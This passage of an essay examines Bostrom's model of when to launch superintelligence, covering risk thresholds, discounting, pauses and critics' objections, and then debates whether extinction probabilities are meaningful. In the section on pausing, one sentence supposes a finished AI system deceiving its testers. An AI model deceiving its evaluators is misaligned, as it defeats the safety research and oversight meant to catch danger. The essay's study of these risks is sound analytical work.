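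The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would gain exactly as much as it loses. If the risk has fallen to p, another year lowers it by about kp. The year also lets people live a year of ordinary life, which is worth m1, or 1/1,400, of the prize. Against this, they have a chance m0 of dying during the year, which matters only if the launch would have gone well. Waiting therefore pays as long as

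kp + m1 > m0 (1 − p)

which means until the risk has fallen to

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the same threshold, p*. The appendix's formula for the best launch date, t = (1/k) × ln[p0 (m0 + k) / (m0 − m1)], is the time the risk takes to fall from p0 to p*. If the risk is already below p*, the best time to launch is now.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the continuous rate k is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and p* is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. About 21% of the people now alive would die during the wait, but the rest would face a launch with an 81% chance of success. Life expectancy is 910 years with the wait and 700 without it.

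Slower progress does not always justify a longer wait. With the same starting risk, the best wait is 3.9 years if the risk falls by 50% a year, but if it falls by only 1% a year one should launch immediately, because waiting achieves too little. Long waits are best when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible. At a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, for instance, the formula gives 31 years. (Bostrom's table has 14.3 years here, an error that a reader found by recalculating it.)

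The launch date that maximises people's life expectancy can still carry a very high risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, that date comes when the risk is 32%. Waiting 60 years would cut it to about 2%, but nearly four in five people alive today would be dead by then.

The average also hides a conflict between people's interests. If the starting risk is 50% and progress is 10% a year, someone who can expect 60 more years of ordinary life should want to wait almost 13 years, while someone who can expect only ten should want to wait four months. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor have reason to prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would probably favour one too. He rejects the view that years beyond about seventy add little, because superintelligence might remove the illness and loneliness that old age now brings.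 Even now, more than two thirds of the hospital patients aged 80 and over in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### What is a distant year worth?

The calculation so far counts every year of life equally. People often give less weight to benefits the longer they have to wait for them, which economists represent with a discount rate. Bostrom uses 3% a year as his middle value. He has already included the chance of dying first, so this rate represents pure impatience. At 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the now-or-never limit falls from 97% to 44%.

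Discounting also lengthens the best wait, from 9.4 years to 11.3 in the example. The change is much larger when progress is very slow. If a 50% risk falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 142 years. About 97% of the people now alive would be dead by then, so for them waiting that long is practically the same as never launching.

A better life after the launch shortens the best wait. In the example, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7 if life is twice as good, and to 4.1 if it is ten times as good. Even an infinitely good life would justify waiting about 3.6 years for the risk to fall, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. A large enough improvement also reverses the effect of discounting, since impatient people want the better life to start soon. Raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if life is no better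 after the launch, but shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7 if life is twice as good.

The last adjustment is for the diminishing value of extra years. Ten more years mean more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this with the utility function

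u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

where x is the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years and γ sets how fast the value of additional years falls. Studies in health economics suggest values of γ from 0.15 to 0.35, and he uses 0.26.

The table shows the effect of adding these adjustments one after another. The waits are from the paper and assume a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year. The limits follow from the paper's formulas.

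| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| Also, extra years have diminishing value | 61% | 8.4 years |

The best length of delay changes much less than the highest acceptable risk. This gives some support to Bostrom's claim that moderate delays are best under many assumptions, but little reason to trust any particular figure for the highest acceptable risk.

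A γ of 0.26 is also fairly low for a choice like this. Without discounting, it makes a life 35 times as long about 14 times as valuable, so the limit is still 93%. A person would turn down an even chance of death or 1,400 more years only if their γ were above about 0.8, yet many people would probably turn it down. Either the estimates from health economics do not apply to such long lives, or people care about things that a count of life-years leaves out.

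### A pause at the end

Bostrom divides the time before a launch into two phases, because nobody can launch superintelligence today and safety research may not progress at a steady rate. In the first phase, developers are working towards a system capable enough to launch, and in the second they have one but hold it back. He expects safety research to progress fastest at the start of the second phase, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of this phase, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

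Under this schedule, the first 1.3 years of the pause cut the risk by almost half. If the system is available now and has a 50% chance of killing everyone, the best pause in the scenario with slower later progress is 1.3 years, which lowers that chance to 26%. If the system is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then, the best pause is again 1.3 years for a starting risk of 50%, but under four months for a starting risk of 20%.

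If developers can also shorten the first phase, doing so is often worthwhile because the period of rapid safety progress then starts earlier. Bostrom sums up this strategy of hurrying through the first phase and then pausing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is to skip the five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

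These results depend heavily on the assumed schedule. Many of the best pauses in his table last exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, which are the points where he assumes progress slows down. If a finished system were harder to study than its predecessors, for instance because it could deceive its testers, there might be no period of rapid progress and no reason to hurry towards it.

He also adds safety tests. Developers do not know at first which of seven risk levels, from 1% to 99%, applies to their system. They test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its current risk. Such tests can identify very dangerous systems but are poor at distinguishing a risk of 10% from one of 20%. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. In the five-year scenario with 10% progress, testing lengthens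 the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk, because developers no longer hold back systems that are probably safe. He notes that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about wealth. He considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. A planner can switch it off at any time and keep the level of consumption reached. Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing everything, so the planner should stop once a year of life is worth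 ten times a year's consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, again measured by γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The planner should then run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times as high and the cumulative risk of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, and the planner should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a cumulative risk of about 4%. Economists use both values of γ, and the choice between them changes the tolerable risk of extinction by a factor of more than seven.

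Bostrom, summarising Jones, notes that the prospect of longer lives makes a planner much more willing to take risks. People who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives for more wealth, but they may have reason to do so for many more years of life. With Jones's figures and a γ of 2, even unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from six units to seven, which would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven, or 14%. If AI also doubled everyone's remaining lifespan, the limit would be 57% (without discounting).

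In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025) ask how much people should give up to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They find that even a low probability of extinction justifies large spending on safety, and that in some of their scenarios a representative person would prefer not to develop such AI at all. Jones's value of life implies that a person should be willing to give up nearly 6% of their consumption for the rest of their life to remove a one-off 1% chance of extinction. To remove a 10% chance, they should be willing to give up 45% if γ is 1 and 38% if γ is 2. The choice of γ therefore has much less effect on how much people should pay for safety than on how much risk they should take for growth.

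### Leaving out future people

Bostrom deliberately leaves out the impersonal view and what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, digital minds with moral status, and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and trying to delay it could backfire. It might move development to less careful countries or to the military, let computing power build up so that a later advance is more sudden, or turn into a permanent ban. He thinks a leading developer using up its own head start is a relatively attractive way to pause, because that pause ends when competitors catch up.

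These qualifications did not satisfy the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, he is dismayed that Bostrom, an early advocate of reducing existential risk, now argues for taking so much of it. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless policies based on his paper as mere consequences of a perspective he was exploring. Bostrom originally planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, and Häggström holds him responsible for publishing the half about existing people first.

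The omission makes a large difference. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the danger of launching with the danger that something else destroys humanity first. If future people count for enough, m0 in the formula for p* becomes the rate at which other dangers threaten the whole species, instead of the 2.5% annual rate at which individuals die. Suppose that the threat to the species is 0.1% a year, that a successful launch would end it, and that the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best wait is then 38 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch is below 1% instead of 19%. Some risk is still worth taking. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept even more.

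The answer can change even if people do not adopt the impersonal view. One reader reran Bostrom's model, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years before launch instead of eight months. They could still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from 19% to 6%.

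When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, he told critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He regards it as one part of a more plausible overall view, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that no society should base its decisions on the view. He gave the example of everyone becoming infertile but otherwise living happily until they die. Nearly any politician would call that a catastrophe, he argued, but if only the well-being of existing people counts, the end of humanity would not in itself be a loss. Bostrom answered that governments do far more for their present citizens than for distant generations, and often leave their descendants large debts. Both can be right, since people may care much less about future generations than about themselves but still care whether there are any.

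The evidence about what people think is mixed. Another participant cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people do not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* sets the far future aside for a different reason. It argues that almost nobody would accept devastating harm in the coming decades for benefits over the next billion years, because we cannot predict consequences over such periods. This is a good objection to precise claims about the far future, but it is weaker against a concern about extinction, because we can predict that if everyone dies there will be no later generations.

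Habryka also objected that the paper's conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only from a person-affecting perspective. His objection to that sentence is fair, although the abstract and opening pages state the restriction clearly. For a reader who gives future people even moderate weight, the calculation does not show that a launch with a 19% risk of extinction is a good idea.

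### A 97% chance or 97% of people?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also be the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. A reader drew out what this implies. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give 1,400 more years to the other 3%. Life expectancy would be 42 years, the same as with a 97% chance that everyone dies, and slightly better than the 40 years people have without a launch. Most people would find it monstrous to kill 97% of people for certain, and if the two launches are equivalent, they should also reject the one with a 97% chance of killing everyone.

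The reader added that anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the second deal worse, because it very probably ends humanity, while the first leaves about 240 million people who can have descendants. This is close to Parfit's comparison between a war that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone.

Bostrom replied that he had meant only to show that a launch raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also gave two reasons why the deals might differ. Killing a random part of the population may be worse than letting technology progress, even if the expected consequences are the same. And the lottery leaves survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives, which matters to people who care about equality of outcomes.

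The first reason is somewhat persuasive, but it also limits the comparison with surgery. If killing people is worse than failing to save them, a developer who launches a system that might kill everyone needs a stronger justification than an increase in life expectancy. A surgeon also has the patient's permission. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority. He criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent at all. Bostrom told another critic that analysing a choice does not settle who should make it. That is true, but a person who would gain life expectancy from a gamble may still object to someone else taking it for them.

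### What life-years leave out

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They may also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. He argued that deciding by life-years is like deciding whether to operate on a patient without considering the patient's preferences.

Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences but doubted that they all favour delay. A grandparent might accept a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but the grandchild might want an earlier one to save the grandparent, so concern for relatives could roughly cancel out. A wish to understand the world might not favour delay either, since most people already don't understand most technology, and AI might explain it better. He conceded that a preference for the world not to end belongs to the analysis he had set aside.

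The wish for humanity to continue matters most, because it does not cancel out. People alive today can have this wish, so even a view that counts only existing people has to include it if the view counts what they want and not just how well their lives go. Häggström suspects that an average person, asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%. The person would more likely find the question absurd. A defender of taking the risk could reply that people underestimate how much they would enjoy such a long life. Häggström considers it unacceptably paternalistic to act on that reply when doing so carries a 95% chance of killing everyone.

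### How much depends on the 1,400 years?

A reader complained that the figure of 1,400 years looked arbitrary, and that with a million or a billion years, an immediate launch would be best under the model in all but extreme cases. Bostrom admitted that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. He said that under his later models, which include discounting and diminishing value, an immediate launch would not always be best even if people could live for a billion years.

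His basic timing model does not either. The table applies his formulas to different life expectancies after a successful launch. The calculations assume a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, equal quality of life and no discounting.

| Life expectancy after launch | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 19.5 years |
| 100 years | 60% | 13.9 years |
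| 200 years | 80% | 11.2 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 1 million years | 99.996% | 9.1 years |

Raising the assumed life expectancy from 1,400 years to a million shortens the best wait by only about three months. A longer life makes success more valuable, but it increases the loss from a failed launch and the loss from dying while waiting in the same proportion. Whether superintelligence would defeat ageing matters much more. If it only raised life expectancy to 60 years, the best wait would be twice as long, and the highest acceptable risk of death would fall from near certainty to a third.

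Another reader questioned the assumption that everyone would get the longer life. If only 3,000 billionaires got it, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, and the highest acceptable risk would be about one in 80,000. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the 97% figure assumes the treatments are both invented and distributed to everyone.

The estimate that people would live 40 years without superintelligence should be checked as carefully as the estimate that they would live 1,400 with it. If ordinary medical research raised the first figure to 100, the best wait in the basic model would go from 9.4 years to 17. Bostrom examines a larger change in his two-phase model, where death rates fall to the 1,400-year level once a capable system exists, even before anyone launches it. For a system five years away, with a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of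 10% a year, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.1. A reader objected that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but says it has been slow so far. Less powerful AI might speed it up, which he takes as another reason to pause late.

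## Can an event that has never happened have a probability?

The calculations so far start from a probability that humanity dies out. Bostrom tried many starting values, but anyone who wants to act on his results has to supply their own. Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can get that probability by counting past cases, and some critics conclude that it doesn't exist. Whether they are right depends partly on what a probability is.

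### Frequencies, tendencies and beliefs

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability, interpretations of* (1998) distinguishes five concepts of probability and holds that none covers every legitimate use of the word. The ideas that matter most here are probability as a frequency, as a physical tendency and as a degree of belief.

On the frequency view, the probability of an event is the share of similar cases in which it happens. This suits dice and car accidents but not single events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. Some defenders therefore define probability as the frequency an endless series of trials would produce. Richard von Mises, the best known of them, accepted that single cases then have no probability. He thought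 the phrase "probability of death" was meaningless when applied to one person, and he would presumably have said the same about one species.

A single object can have a physical tendency, or propensity. A radium atom has about a 0.0004 chance of decaying within a year, whether or not other radium atoms exist. The world might have a similar tendency to destroy itself, but no physical theory gives its size. Some uncertainties do not involve a tendency at all. The billionth digit of pi is fixed, but someone who has not looked it up can still reasonably be 50% confident that it is even.

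That 50% is a credence, and so are the probabilities in calculations about extinction. People can have a credence in any claim they understand, including a claim about something that has never happened, so in this sense such an event can have a probability. It is harder to explain what could make one credence better than another.

### Betting prices

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave credences an exact meaning in the 1920s and 1930s by connecting them with bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A person's credence in the event is p if p dollars is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy the ticket or sell it. (Strictly, the prize should be in units of value to the person, because a dollar means more to a pauper than to a billionaire.)

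Ramsey and de Finetti then argued that rational credences must obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who is 51% confident that a claim is true and 51% confident that it is false. They would pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. If a bookmaker sells them both tickets, they spend $1.02 and get back $1, so they lose two cents whatever happens. If they were 49% confident in each, they would sell the bookmaker both tickets for 98 cents and have to pay out $1, again losing two cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. It is a theorem that anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book. A converse theorem shows that, with suitable limits on the bets, anyone whose prices obey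 the rules is not.

The same test can expose conflicts that are harder to see. Suppose somebody thinks AI has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. They also think it 1% likely that AI will help attackers shut down the US power grid for a day, and say that such an attack would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These three numbers are inconsistent. The attack scenario alone implies an extinction risk of 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times their overall estimate. This person has to change at least one of the numbers, and would probably not have noticed the problem without writing them down.

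But the rules only require credences to be consistent with one another. People who put P(doom) at 0.01% and people who put it at 95% can both satisfy them, and so can a person who is 99.9% sure that a particular English sentence rules the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses nearly this example to show how permissive the strictest followers of de Finetti have to be. Most philosophers also want credences to be tied to evidence, for instance by matching known frequencies where they exist, but there are none for human extinction.

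### A bet nobody can collect

During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The money would then have been worthless, so nobody should pay anything for such a bet, however large the payout, even if they think the end of the world is quite likely. If we measured credence by betting prices, everyone's credence in extinction would therefore be zero.

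Someone who expects extinction could bet on it by taking $100 now and promising to repay a larger sum if humanity still exists in ten years. At 7% annual interest, a borrower with no fear of extinction would repay about $197. A borrower who gives extinction a 1% chance should be willing to promise about $199, because there is a 1% chance of never having to pay. But an unworried borrower would also owe about $199 if the interest rate were 7.1%. A bet like this could reveal a belief that extinction is 50% likely, but it could hardly distinguish a 1% credence from a slightly stronger preference for having money now.

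Ramsey had a more general method that does not depend on bookmakers. He thought that every decision is in a sense a bet, and he derived people's credences from their preferences among all kinds of options. For extinction, one can compare leaving the risk from AI as it is with pressing a button that removes that risk, changes nothing else, and then kills everyone with probability q. Someone who would press the button if q were 0.1% but not if q were 10% has a credence in extinction from AI somewhere between the two. Extinction is equally bad in either case, so the comparison does not depend on how bad it is, and nobody needs to survive to collect a payout.

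The uncollectable bet therefore makes credences in extinction hard to measure, but it does not prove that they are meaningless. A separate problem is that many people would have no idea whether to press the button at 1%, 2% or 5%, and no amount of careful questioning would reveal a precise number that they had all along.

### Champagne and copper

The economist Frank Knight made the classic case against such numbers in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He argued that we can calculate some probabilities, as with dice, and take others from records, as fire insurers do, but must estimate the rest by judgement because the situations are too unusual to group with others. A champagne producer knows roughly what share of the bottles will burst and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost, but a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such record. Knight called the measurable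 cases "risk" and the others "uncertainty", and explained profit as the reward for bearing uncertainty that nobody can insure against.

John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction in 1937, in an article defending his *General Theory*. Unlike roulette, the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time were uncertain in his sense. He wrote that there is no scientific basis for any calculable probability about such matters and that "we simply do not know."

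Keynes's example of a European war is relevant to extinction because war came two years later, and some guesses about it had been better than others. A reader in 1937 who was 60% confident of war within five years had a better view of the future than one who was 1% confident, although Keynes was right that neither could have derived the figure scientifically. In the same passage, he remarks that the need to decide makes us behave as if we had properly added up the advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability. He was describing how people cover up their ignorance, but defenders of explicit probabilities now use much the same point to justify them.

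### Discoveries nobody can foresee

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more general objection to predicting history. He argued that history depends on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Someone in the year 1200, for example, could not have given the internet even a low probability, because they could not have conceived of it. The physicist David Deutsch has developed Popper's argument, and some of his readers have used it to argue against longtermism.

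This objection doesn't rule out all long-range forecasting. Life insurers write policies that run for forty years, and their forecasts are much better than guesses even though death rates depend on medicine that nobody has invented yet. An unforeseeable discovery rules out a forecast only if the outcome depends heavily on what the discovery is. The chance that AI causes extinction plausibly depends on such discoveries, including methods for controlling AI that may or may not exist. Still, people can at least describe that possibility now, whereas nobody in 1200 could have described the internet. The objection is stronger against a credence of 1% in ten million safe centuries, because that requires a view about everything that anybody will ever invent.

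Another version of the objection relies on there being infinitely many possible futures. The share of an infinite collection that has some property can depend on the order in which the collection is listed. Even numbers seem to make up half of all whole numbers, but if they are put only in every fourth place (1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on), their share becomes a quarter. Critics infer that no definite share of possible futures contains extinction, so its probability is undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same reordering as a problem for theories that define probability as a frequency in an infinite sequence. The problem doesn't apply to credences, because they are not shares of a list. If it did, rain tomorrow couldn't have a probability either, since tomorrow can also go in infinitely many ways.

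The Popperians' most practical complaint is about the comparison with bednets. The estimate that bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000 rests on measurements and careful calculation, while Greaves and MacAskill's suggestion that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes is a supposition. Putting both into the same formula makes them look equally solid. If invented numbers are weighed against measured ones, anyone can make any charity look inferior by inventing a bigger number for an alternative.

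Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answers part of this question in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* by arguing that a probability only describes the balance between outcomes. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a biased coin for someone who has no idea which side it favors. The two probabilities rest on very different amounts of knowledge, but Alexander argues that anyone who wants to know what a probability is based on can ask.

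For a single bet, he is right that the two coins are worth the same. They differ in how much one should revise the probability after seeing evidence. If every degree of bias was equally likely to begin with, ten heads in a row raise the chance of another head to 11/12, whereas for a coin known to be fair it stays at one half. Similarly, a week of research might change an invented number by a factor of ten and leave a measured one almost unchanged. That is a reason to do the research before spending the billion, but a table of expected values with one figure per option doesn't show it.

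Critics in this tradition also propose choosing without probabilities. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends thinking of possible actions, criticizing them, and repeating this until one action survives. This is good advice for finding better options. But one common criticism of a plan is that it guards against an event too unlikely to worry about, and it is hard to see how to assess that criticism without some idea of how likely the event is.

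### Past cases, theory or judgement

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most careful recent version of the sceptical case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and say they largely agree with Alexander about them. They ask how a forecaster could justify a particular number to someone who doubts it, and find only three ways, which are close to Knight's: appealing to past cases, to a reliable theory, or to personal judgement.

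Estimating a probability from past cases requires a reference class, the set of cases that are supposed to resemble the event. Choosing one is never entirely objective. A man estimating his chance of living to 80 could count himself among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors, and each group has a different survival rate. For car accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, the choice of data might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction from AI is even less like past events, which can therefore offer only qualitative lessons about it.

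A rough calculation shows how bad the problem is. If an event has happened in s out of n past cases, a rule due to Laplace puts the chance that it happens in the next case at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose we count AI as one more technology and there have been a thousand important ones, none of which wiped out humanity. The rule gives 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. If we count AI as a transformation on the scale of farming and industry, there have been only two, and the rule gives 25%. We could also think of humanity as a species meeting a more capable rival. At least four other kinds of human were alive when our own species was young, and all four have died out, which gives 5/6, or 83%. None of these classes is absurd, and together they support almost any P(doom) that anyone has published. (The first two are also biased towards safety, because nobody is left to count a technology that killed everyone.)

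A theory can replace past cases if it is reliable enough. A poker player can calculate the chance of a flush without records of past hands because the composition of the deck is known. Asteroid impact is Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of an existential risk for which such a theory exists. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and the relation between size and frequency lets them estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests and some physics help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is much less well supported than those about asteroids, and it doesn't help estimate whether people would lose control.

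The contrast is real, though less sharp than it looks. The frequency of impacts comes from physics and observation, but whether ruined harvests would kill all the survivors depends on how people would cope. Greaves and MacAskill assumed a 1% chance that a very large impact would end humanity, and Thorstad assumed a much lower figure for smaller asteroids. Even the best estimate of an existential risk therefore includes a judgement of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. The asteroid estimate is better because the measured frequency of large impacts is low enough to show that the total risk is tiny, even if every such impact would end humanity.

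The remaining option is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that good judgement also has to draw on past cases or theory, so it is not really a third source of knowledge and only lets forecasters avoid explaining how they used the other two. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and specialist forecasters gave 0.38%, even though the participants had months to persuade one another. A forecaster's judgement might still deserve trust if they had done well on similar questions, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, and the usual scoring methods work poorly for very rare events.

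The two have kept to this position. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, their long 2025 essay, repeats the argument and adds that the consequences of policies are as uncertain as the probabilities, in both direction and size. A later guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, warns against "the false comfort of prediction". Their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, asks for stronger justification when governments restrict people because of harms that have not yet happened, but does not return to how to estimate those harms.

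The 2025 essay also defines "speculative" risks as those for which we do not know whether the true risk is zero but could find out. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already on course either to hit or to miss, and further observation showed which. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in this category. They exclude nuclear war because they think the uncertainty about it comes from how the future unfolds, and more observation would not remove much of it.

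This distinction only weakly supports their earlier argument. The 2% for YR4 reflected only astronomers' ignorance, yet it was a sound probability and gave them a reason to keep looking. But an estimate of 10% for nuclear war has few past cases and no reliable theory behind it. YR4 and AI differ in the quality of the evidence, and calling both speculative hides that. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects six of the essay's claims, including the "speculative" category.

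### In defence of the numbers

Alexander first argues that percentages can express differences in likelihood that ordinary phrases obscure. Suppose a team of engineers reports that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. People are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, but the three chances differ greatly. One could invent more phrases, such as "extraordinarily unlikely bordering on impossible", and explain to everyone what they mean, but percentages already make these distinctions. A percentage need not imply more precision than "fairly unlikely" does, and a space agency might reasonably prepare for a 25% chance but not for a 5% one.

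People can still disagree about what a percentage implies. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her P(doom) was only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if their number were about a thousand times lower. But Khan's figure made the disagreement visible, and two people who both said "unlikely" might never have discovered it.

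Numbers also make changes of mind easier to follow. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. The invasion began on 24 February. This war had no satisfactory reference class either, so forecasts can be useful without one. But the forecasters could watch the situation develop from week to week, and they learned the outcome within three months. With extinction from AI, people disagree about which developments would count as evidence.

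Alexander also discusses Samotsvety, a group of highly successful forecasters. Events to which they assign a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. If they give a president a 17% chance of impeachment, an oil trader would do better relying on that number than guessing. Alexander suggests that anyone who denies this is really a probability, because the presidency in question happens only once, could call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way.

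This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks single events cannot have useful probabilities. It relies on the forecasters having answered hundreds of questions like this one, so it justifies using the word "probability" for extinction but not any particular value. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about impeachment, but he thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

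Alexander's weakest claim is that a person who knew nothing at all about whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50%. This relies on what Keynes named the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probabilities if we have no reason to prefer one. But the result depends on how we divide up the alternatives, so total ignorance does not determine a probability. Someone equally ignorant about AI, pandemics and asteroids would have to give each a 50% chance of being the thing that ends humanity. These chances add up to 150%, even though at most one of the three can be what ends humanity. A bookmaker could charge this person $1.50 for three tickets, each paying $1 if a different one of the three ends humanity, and never have to pay out more than $1. Alexander's main point survives because he adds that nobody is totally ignorant. We know that most technologies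 do not destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts.

Sceptics make judgements of likelihood too. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One of their readers objected that if the evidence is too poor to support a probability of extinction, it is hard to see how it could support that claim. They could answer that comparing two policies is sometimes easier than estimating the total risk, just as the original risk doesn't affect the calculation when a programme lowers it by a known amount. But they would still need to give reasons for their comparison, and a forecaster could fairly ask how confident they are in it.

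### Does every choice reveal a probability?

Some defenders of explicit probabilities argue that nobody can avoid them. When a government decides whether to fund a programme to prevent extinction, they say, it implicitly judges whether the risk is high enough to justify the spending, so it might as well state the probability it is assuming and let others examine it.

An observer can learn much less than this from a choice. The programme against extinction costs the equivalent of 1,000 lives. If a government that counts only the eight billion people now alive rejects it on expected-value grounds, it must think the programme lowers the risk by less than one in eight million. If it counts a hundred trillion future people, it must think the reduction is below one in a hundred billion. An observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell which of these the government believes, or whether it refused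 for political reasons unrelated to the risk.

Ramsey and his successors proved that one can derive both probabilities and values from a person's preferences, but only if the person has preferences about an enormous range of options and those preferences satisfy strict consistency rules. Even then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can represent the same preferences in other ways that do not use probabilities. The theorems therefore do not show that people already have these numbers in their heads.

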